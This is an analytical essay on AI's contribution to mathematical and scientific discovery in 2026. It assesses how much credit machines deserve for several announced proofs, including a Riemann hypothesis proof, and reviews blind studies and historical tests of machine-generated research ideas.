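Computing has diminishing returns too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to the computing used in training raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing cuts the error by only about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the error would take about a million (2^20) times the computing. But the formula doesn't measure how useful a given cut is, and small reductions in prediction error have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

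The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his series on AI and computing. There he argues that recent gains have come largely from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. Both get expensive, because longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses the model, and reinforcement learning may have a model write thousands of words and learn from them only whether the final answer was right.

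The expense of reinforcement learning was easy to miss while it was a small part of training. If it accounts for 1% of the computing, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill by only 9%. If it accounts for half, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A company can make a cheap tenfold increase once or twice, but each one after that requires a much larger budget.

The main reply is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing, as the hundredfold saving between two versions of Gemini Deep Think shows. A better training method could change Ord's calculation in the same way, although nobody can plan when one will be found. Defenders of continued progress can also cite mathematics. By Understanding AI's count, exactly six months passed between the first time a language model settled a somewhat famous problem and the release of the Riemann proof. That pace makes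 it hard to argue that progress had already stalled in 2026, but it doesn't refute Ord, who predicted slowing from 2027.

AI companies could run out of money before they run out of computing power. Marcus argues that AI is not profitable enough to justify what companies are spending on it, and he notes that the Riemann proof did little for Anthropic's share price. A famous theorem may bring in no revenue. If investors withdrew, training runs would shrink and progress would probably slow. But existing models would remain, and running them costs far less than developing new ones. Researchers could keep applying them to open problems for years, so a funding collapse would not rule out a breakthrough if those models are already capable of one.

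## What AI has found in mathematics, and how much of it was its own

Results are checked more strictly in mathematics than in any other science, so it is the best place to look for a machine's breakthrough. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, but it is harder to agree on who had the idea behind it and how much that idea matters. Most of the evidence comes from four announcements between May and November 2026, and people contributed very different amounts to each.

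### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two equilateral triangles that share a side, with all sides one unit long, have four corners, and five of the six pairs of corners are one unit apart. A regular hexagon with sides of the same length, together with its centre, makes seven points with 12 such pairs.

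Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than n, and eventually more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n above 1. By 1984 mathematicians had proved only that it grows no faster than n^(4/3). For a million points, ignoring constant factors, n^1.01 is about 1.15 million and n^(4/3) is 100 million.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its language models had resolved the conjecture, which Understanding AI calls "somewhat famous". Erdős had already chosen the problem and framed it so precisely that only the argument was missing, which the model supplied. The result is evidence that a machine can propose an idea, but not that it can choose or frame a problem. Whether it was a breakthrough depends on what geometers do with the method, which is hard to judge after only six months.

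### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the equations becomes infinite after a finite time.

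The risk comes from the term (u·∇)u, through which the flow acts on itself. A much simpler equation carries the same risk. If dy/dt = y² and y starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Viscosity counteracts this growth, as the term −νy does in dy/dt = y² − νy. With the same start, y decays to zero if ν = 2, but if ν = 0.5 it still blows up, at about t = 1.39. For a real fluid in three dimensions, nobody knew which effect wins.

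This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of them. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 autonomous agents had found a blow-up. The agents ran on an unreleased model and worked under the mathematicians' direction, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI says the run took 88 hours.

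The agents solved the version with an outside force, which is easier than the version without one because a well-chosen force can help drive the fluid towards a blow-up. This version is still allowed under the official statement of the problem. A mathematician can solve the problem either by proving that smooth solutions without a force always last, or by finding a smooth starting state and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts.

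It is less clear who had the idea. "Autonomous" describes how the agents ran, and the mathematicians directing them may have suggested much or little of the approach. Other people were also close to the same result. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* notes. Those two had already constructed blow-ups for related equations using rougher forces. So even if the agents found every step themselves, human work had already shown that the version with an outside force was promising to study.

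Buckmaster and OpenAI were in contact before the announcement and disagree about what happened. Buckmaster accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of pressing him to take Alpöge's name off the work because of Alpöge's job at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reports. Alpöge had worked on the fluid problem in a personal capacity. He later praised OpenAI's "good taste" in mathematics and wrote that its earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

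This allegation is about credit between people. It would affect the agents' share only if mathematical ideas had passed from Buckmaster to OpenAI, and pressure over a co-author's name is not evidence of that. But the contact makes it harder to treat the two efforts as independent discoveries.

OpenAI formalised its result in Lean, but in October Anders Hansen's team found a mismatch between the paper and the code. If the code contains a different solution, someone who reads the paper to learn what the agents thought of is not reading the argument that Lean checked. Buckmaster had been more cautious in September, when he held back a further result of his own because Lean had not yet verified it, according to Computational Complexity.

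On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, a blow-up with no outside force. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day. The blow-up proof relies on a computer certificate, a record of calculations that other people could check, but they had not released it, so outsiders could not confirm that part of the argument.

### Seven hundred papers in one night

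On the night of 5 October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, in 722 papers according to CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician of 45 years' experience. Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026) notes that the papers had no authors to sign them. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and said they came from about 4,000 problems. Nearly all were the work of a single agent responding to a single prompt.

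If each group answers one problem, the system succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried, and more than 3,600 produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. The successes are still impressive, since each solved an open problem, but the published papers are a selected sample and don't show what the model typically produces.

This release is better evidence of autonomy than the Navier–Stokes result. A mathematician who directs agents over several days can repeatedly nudge them towards a good approach, while someone who writes only one prompt would have to put the insight into that prompt, which is hardly practical for thousands of problems in many fields. People posed the problems and assembled the list, but the AI proposed almost all of the approaches.

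The checking was less thorough. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had admitted the results without a formal proof could contain errors. OpenAI has since retracted some papers because of mistakes, according to CNA's commentary. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that even some of the formal proofs OpenAI published in Lean did not match the intended theorem or relied on unusual assumptions. The true number of solved problems is therefore somewhat lower than 372, but nobody yet knows by how much.

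Some of the results clearly mattered to specialists. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French winner of the Fields Medal, often compared to a Nobel Prize, had been working on several of the problems. He told French radio that OpenAI had annihilated his field of research. At the end of October, over 300 people attended a hastily arranged meeting at the Royal Society in London, with 700 more online, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek business paper's account of reporting by the Guardian.

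Distress and crowds reflect how much mathematicians cared about the problems, but existing methods can solve even a field's best-known open problems. To show that the release contained a breakthrough idea, someone would have to use one of its results to do something that was impossible before. At least one result may qualify. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis starts with a result about a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

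### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. It can be stated by giving each power of a prime p (such as 2, 4 and 8 for p = 2) the weight log p, using natural logarithms, and every other number the weight zero. The sum of the weights up to X, known as the von Mangoldt sum, stays close to X. It is about 7.8 for X = 10 and about 94.0 for X = 100. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between the sum and X never grows much faster than √X. At X = 100 the gap is about 6, while √100 is 10.

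Alpöge based his approach on a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the problem is to put an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. The polynomial (x − 3)², for example, has a double zero at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

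Mathematicians had long wanted to do the same for whole numbers, but counting repeated zeros requires derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

In the note announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes how he and Claude overcame this obstacle. He had been working on a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. They replaced derivatives with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain does the job of one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed that the chain for the sum up to X should have √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is 1,000,000.

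Alpöge says this was one of dozens of such contributions, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He adds that the length √X seems obvious in hindsight, presumably because √X is also the size of the gap that the hypothesis allows. The suggestion was important, but Claude made it within an approach that Alpöge had set up. He had chosen Stepanov's method and the toy case, and had found the corresponding situation in the full problem. In the terms used here, he did most of the framing and they shared the proposing, with Claude doing more of it as the work went on.

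The work took about six weeks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began in earnest on 6 October and tried several methods. On 15 November he made the decisive step by combining some of them, and a day later he and Claude had proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

This account of who did what has weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that Alpöge acknowledges limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his description of Claude's parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that sells Claude, and the company had listed its shares on the stock exchange the day before he published. He says a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at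 Cornell, thought Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that he compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

Claude's August result about the zeta function is a useful comparison. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Without an expert to choose the approach, Claude produced a publishable result but not the famous one. However, the two attempts were months apart, and Alpöge and Claude had new material from the October release, so the difference can't all be due to Alpöge.

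#### Who has checked it

The evidence that the proof is correct is very strong. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran the checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

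Under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before late 2028.

No human could read the original proof. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the proof's more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure many outlets repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said on 23 November that he had been joking.

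The length was a poor guide to the depth of the argument. Volunteers could cut only about 8% of the length by deleting unused code, and their version did not compile. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two rewritten versions. One is meant for readers and has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original length, and proves the same main theorems. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter version a day later and found no errors.

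### Grading the four results

The five jobs of research come out as follows.

| Job | Unit distance | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | October release | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Framing it | Human | Human, as far as is known | Human | Mostly Alpöge |
| Proposing the idea | Machine | Machine, with an unknown amount of direction | Machine | Shared; Claude supplied many later steps |
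| Testing it | Unclear | Lean, though code and paper differ | Lean for some; errors found in others | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Recognising its worth | Human | Human | Human | Human |

By Feng and colleagues' standard, most of the October papers would be "essentially autonomous", because AI generated the core content without essential human help. The Riemann proof would not qualify, so the most important of the four results is also the one with the clearest human contribution to the idea. With only four cases, that may be a coincidence. It may also mean that, in autumn 2026, models could settle many open problems alone but still needed a good mathematician to find an approach to the hardest ones.

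The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. Mathematicians had agreed for decades that these problems were important, so the four cases don't test whether a machine can recognise an important problem. Claude's August result does test this a little. Nobody had asked for that theorem, so in a limited sense the model chose it. Anthropic describes the theorem as an unintended by-product, and Claude volunteered to write it up. A model with no sense of what is worth publishing would have reported only that it had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

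The top row is harder to explain away. CNA's commentator argues that the machines of 2026 fall short here. His example is compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets an MRI scanner build its picture from far fewer measurements, so patients spend much less time lying still. He thinks its inventors had to ask the right questions as well as develop new mathematics, and that current models would not have known how to do so on their own. He gives no test of this, and it is easy to underestimate the models, as many people did before the autumn. But the results so far don't contradict him, because people posed the question in all four cases.

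### Did the Riemann hypothesis need new mathematics?

The proof can be judged by a standard set before the result was known. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. If he was right, whoever proved it must have found one or the other.

By the end of November the best evidence was Rubinstein's explanation of the proof, which sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the proof's central idea as building mathematical objects that must be highly divisible, while other reasoning limits how large they can be. For example, the only whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 is zero. The proof relies on a number having too many factors for its size, much as Stepanov's proof relies on a polynomial having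 too many zeros for its degree.

The argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, a connection that Root.cz calls surprising. That is some evidence that the proof meets the second half of Tao's standard. But these areas were already connected. Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, and number theorists have studied elliptic curves for well over a century. The proof may therefore be using old connections in a new way, and specialists will have to judge how new it is.

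There is less support for a new type of mathematics. Volunteers who mapped the original code found that the final argument used only 6.6% of it. The remainder built the tools, many of which were mature theories that people had developed long ago but never put into Lean. Most of the 17 million lines therefore restate human mathematics in Lean. The rest could still contain a new concept, since a concept can be short, but nobody had pointed to one by early December.

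*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that after the announcement Tao appreciated the progress but said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. In October he had expected a proof to be decades away and to need both new mathematics and a new kind of AI. His disappointment is compatible with his March remark, because a proof can contain a new connection before anyone has learned anything from it, and he was speaking when there was little to read except code.

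A more practical test is whether other people can do new things with the method. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to a further family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that Axiom's Lean code compiles, but the code assumes three theorems from the literature without proving them, and someone still has to check that Axiom stated them correctly. If the extension holds, the method was useful beyond its first problem within ten days. That could mean the idea opens a line of work, or only that Alpöge and Claude had left the easiest extensions undone.

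#### A human proof on the way

People might soon have proved the hypothesis anyway. The day Alpöge made his announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on a proof for almost 12 years. Masullo's draft is about 940 pages long and takes a completely different approach. He did not use AI, partly because he worried that a model might reuse his ideas without credit, according to his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford.

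Conrad called the draft credible and saw no major gaps. Masullo was more cautious than his adviser, saying the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes the draft's remaining gaps as substantive. Nobody has confirmed the proof, and many promising attempts on this problem have failed.

If Masullo's proof does hold up, mathematicians would have a rare chance to compare a human proof with a largely machine-made proof of the same theorem, and to see which contains the ideas that others go on to use. It would also weaken any claim that the problem was beyond unaided people. Masullo would have taken about 12 years, against six weeks for Alpöge and Claude. That comparison would be slightly unfair to Masullo, because Alpöge and Claude could draw on OpenAI's results and on many years of other people's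 work.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands contains an idea

Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Many mathematicians had already objected to this way of working. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

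The medallists argue that the real goal is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is only a tool for reaching it and a stand-in for it. *Vitesse contre rigueur, comment l'IA change la recherche scientifique* (Marshall, 2026) quotes this line, along with an image from Tao in which the companies dump raw carcasses on a village's shared table and announce that they have solved its food problem. For most of history the stand-in worked well, because nobody could solve a hard problem without coming to understand it. A machine that solves problems breaks that link, so we can no longer judge how many new ideas a field has gained by counting solved problems.

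Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections will not age well. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades, which is more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that it may take a "village" to interpret a machine's proof, as it sometimes does with a human one. The example is a good answer to anyone who says that a proof must fit in one person's head, but a weaker answer to the medallists, because some person understood each part of the classification when writing it. Nobody had understood some parts of the Riemann proof when it appeared.

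Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, begins *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) with his own attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He noticed that taking differences n times for nth powers always gives the constant n! (3! = 6 for cubes). He did not prove the theorem, but he had found a real pattern for himself, which in Boden's terms was a P-creative idea. People often get ideas like this from problems they fail to solve, and they may have fewer of them if a machine solves the problem first.

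None of this settles whether the idea is in the proof. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complains that the AI proofs she has examined "bury" the ideas. She is criticizing how the proofs are written, which implies that they do contain ideas. Quanta Magazine reports a similar complaint about another paper Alpöge wrote with Claude, on a question in geometry. One expert in the field called it very badly written.

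Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two other results from Alpöge's work in 2026. In July, after a weekend's work with AI, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomial maps. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be undone by another one if a certain quantity calculated from its derivatives is a non-zero constant. A counterexample is a single map for which this fails, and other mathematicians can check it and study why. Williamson says that they quickly understood this one and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, Alpöge's work led to huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. That result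 came with no indication of how anyone had reached it.

Both results were new and involved AI, but by RAND's criterion only the Jacobian counterexample gave people an idea, because it changed how they thought. The Hadamard result alone doesn't show whether it came from an equally good idea that nobody has seen or from a very large search with no idea behind it.

The Riemann proof is moving from the second kind towards the first. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page account of the mathematics, though several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could easily follow. Others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. By about the beginning of December, Defector reported that at least some Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to write his account, and AI also did much of the work on the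 longer ones. No one has yet reviewed any of these accounts in full without a machine's help.

Rubinstein and the models helping him may be adding ideas that the original lacked, as good expositors often do. Several mathematicians could test this by studying the code separately and then comparing what they take its central idea to be. If they all named the conflict between divisibility and size, that idea was almost certainly in the proof on 20 November, before any person had understood it.

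## Blind comparisons and historical tests of machine ideas

Famous proofs are a poor sample of the ideas AI systems produce, because companies announce successes and seldom publish failures. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting machine ideas before anyone knows how good they are and having experts judge them without knowing their source. Most such experiments used models that were old by late 2026, so we can learn more from them about how to measure ideas than about what the newest models can do.

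### Rating ideas before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language processing researchers to write one project proposal each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. It read related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded the many near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them blind.

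On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the machine's proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Overall scores were about equal. The machine's proposals seemed slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When Si picked the machine's best proposals by hand instead of using the model's ranking, their overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the model's.

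The human proposals were not the writers' best work. Most writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to sort proposals into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covered only projects about prompting language models, which a researcher can finish in a few months, and few breakthroughs would fit that format.

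A novel proposal is also worth little if it fails when someone tries it. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers a human or machine proposal. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

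| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's ideas had their scores fall significantly more than the human ideas did on every measure, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the evidence favors the human ideas on overall quality. But the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each project counts once, the final gap could be due to chance.

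Luck in the first round may also explain some of the fall. The 24 machine ideas that people carried out had scored 5.38 overall, while the 49 in the main AI group of 2024 averaged 4.83, so reviewers may have overrated this batch. Measured from the 2024 averages, the machine's ideas would have lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.7, which is a smaller difference in the same direction. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a 2024 model could write proposals that looked better than they were, and that expert ratings of untested ideas are a weak guide to their value.

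### Asking scientists about their own problems

Bao, Wu and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to separate the scientific puzzle in each from the hypothesis its authors proposed. Then 26 language models suggested their own hypotheses for the puzzles, and 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models generated from the scientists' own papers.

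People rarely proposed null hypotheses, which claim that some effect or relationship does not exist, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues blame the training text, since journals prefer positive findings and failed experiments often go unpublished. This could matter for breakthroughs. When Einstein dropped the ether, he was betting that something physicists had long searched for did not exist. But the finding only covers what models propose by default. They had not been asked for null hypotheses, and a user who wants them can ask for them in the prompt.

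The scientists surveyed also rated ideas close to their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. A one-point rise in an idea's rated probability of being true was associated with a rise of 0.31 in willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 for a one-point rise in rated novelty. A panel like this is a reasonable way to find useful next steps, but a poor way to find ideas that overturn what its members believe. It would probably have given Shechtman's crystals a low score.

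Replacing the panel with a model doesn't help much. Bao and colleagues asked three leading systems to rate the same ideas, and the systems' scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the idea a biologist had rated more novel 69% of the time. But that model has learned the panel's preferences, including its caution.

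### Questions that already have answers

Using questions with an answer key avoids disagreement between judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,125 questions based on steps in real research projects, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. In December 2025 the best models answered 75% correctly in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 86% on a popular set of general science questions, so it did worse on the research steps than on exam knowledge.

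Average scores hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule but 23% on reading structures from one kind of spectrum. Raising its reasoning setting above medium barely improved its results. Leading models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions, which weakens the case for using several models as independent judges.

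None of these questions requires a new idea, so Song and colleagues also gave models whole projects, in which the models had to propose hypotheses, get results from simulations or experiments, and revise their hypotheses. Some models did well on projects despite scoring badly on the related questions. Trying something, seeing the result and trying again apparently made up for gaps in knowledge. If so, a low score on the questions is weak evidence that a model cannot discover anything.

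### Unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to set open questions and still have well-informed judges. In summer 2026 they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a top conference.

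They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for any quality. But the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, took the weak results as refutations and settled for safer ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

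The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that can recognise bad research could be used to train one that does better research. They admit they can't tell whether the reviewer was recognising quality or would have rejected any paper, since both papers were bad.

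Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The judges had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so nobody knows how an outsider would have done. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, so a fault in the first set-up is a less likely explanation. The results show that mid-2026 agents are weak specifically at deciding what counts as a fair test of an idea and when to go back to it, but not that this weakness is permanent.

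Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks in which agents beat human experts, including making a small language model train faster. In August 2026 Anthropic compared its automated researchers with ideas from 28 people. For breakthroughs, the relevant comparison is with the best human idea, which is much harder to beat than the middle one. A machine exactly as good as a randomly chosen participant has about an even chance of beating the middle idea, but only 1 chance in 29 of beating all 28.

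### Rediscovering relativity

In all these experiments, nobody knows yet which of the new ideas will turn out to matter. A historical test avoids this problem by using a discovery whose importance is settled. The tester gives a model only what people knew before the discovery and sees whether the model can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Others have suggested testing for special relativity, with a cut-off just before 1905.

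Historical tests of machine ideas predate language models. In the 1970s and 1980s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built a program called BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The law says that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its year, is the same for every planet. In units where the Earth's distance and year are both 1, Jupiter's are 5.2 and 11.86, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141. BACON found the law by trying products and ratios of the numbers. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that its makers had given it only the two quantities that mattered. Kepler had to work out that these were the ones to compare, amid many other observations and beliefs about the planets.

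A model can also learn about a past discovery through its training. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025) reports a kind of historical test run in April 2024 with GPT-4, a model already old by 2026. The task came from Jacques Monod and François Jacob's Nobel-winning work on how genes control other genes in bacteria. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to find out how three genes called P, I and O affect the production of an enzyme. It scored 1 out of 4, while people who had done the same task in the 1990s averaged 1.67.

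GPT-4 recognised the bacterium and the sugar, and relied largely on textbook knowledge to answer. P is a promoter in real bacteria, a stretch of DNA where the copying of a gene starts, but it did nothing in the simulation. GPT-4 called it a promoter and stuck to that when the experiments contradicted it. It also designed all its experiments at once instead of using the result of one to plan the next. The model showed a clear case of confirmation bias, although Jeannot lists freedom from this bias among the advantages of AI in science.

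The study's title claims much more than this. Ding and Li ran one model twice, and the human average was also below half marks, with a wide spread. GPT-4 lost some points for statements that are true of real bacteria. The experiment is better evidence that a familiar problem is a bad test of discovery than that AI cannot make discoveries.

#### Models trained on old text

The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch on old text alone, and a few groups have started. In late 2025 a team led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights and fixed cut-off dates, the earliest in 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and described landmark experiments to it. He reported that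 it sometimes suggested light comes in definite amounts of energy, but he thought the model was too small to reason properly. None of these researchers reported that their model had derived relativity.

Keeping later knowledge out of these tests is difficult. Libraries misdate scans, and new editions of old books have modern introductions and footnotes. If one in every 100,000 documents that pass a filter is modern, a collection of 100 million will contain 1,000 modern documents. Talkie's developers found that an earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Modern knowledge can also enter during later stages of training, because developers often use a modern model to write exercises or grade answers. The prompt can introduce it too, since someone who describes the three experiments that led to quantum theory has already done much of the work of choosing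 them.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, so a model trained only on that text might fail because it reasons poorly. A modern model reasons well, but its training data explains relativity thousands of times, and telling it to ignore those explanations is not a reliable control.

The cut-off date also changes what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had published a prediction that the Sun bends starlight, by half as much as his finished theory would give. A model with a 1911 cut-off would be finishing Einstein's work, which is still very hard but easier than starting from nothing. With a cut-off just before 1905, a grader who marks Einstein's theory as correct and Lorentz's as wrong is using hindsight.

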